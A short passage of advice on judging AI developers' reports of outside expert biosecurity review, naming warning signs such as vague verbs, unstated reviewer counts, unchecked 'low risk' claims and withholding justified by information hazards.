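Vague verbs such as "engaged with" are the easiest warning sign to spot. A large number of experts or a unanimous verdict is also a warning sign if the developer doesn't say how many of the experts examined this model.

A statement may also give a conclusion that readers can't check. A developer that reports "low risk" should compare the model with named public tools and say what wasn't tested. For an open-weight release, the developer should also say whether anyone tested an altered copy of the model.

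A developer that lists its safeguards but identifies nothing that changed because of the outside experts' review may have consulted them too late or received no useful advice. Referring to an appendix is fine if it contains the tests, scores and reviewers' conclusions, but readers should check that it does.

Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold a score or an output, but they very rarely have a biosecurity reason to withhold the number of reviewers, the dates of the review or whether anyone dissented. A developer's claim that information hazards explain those omissions deserves particular suspicion.
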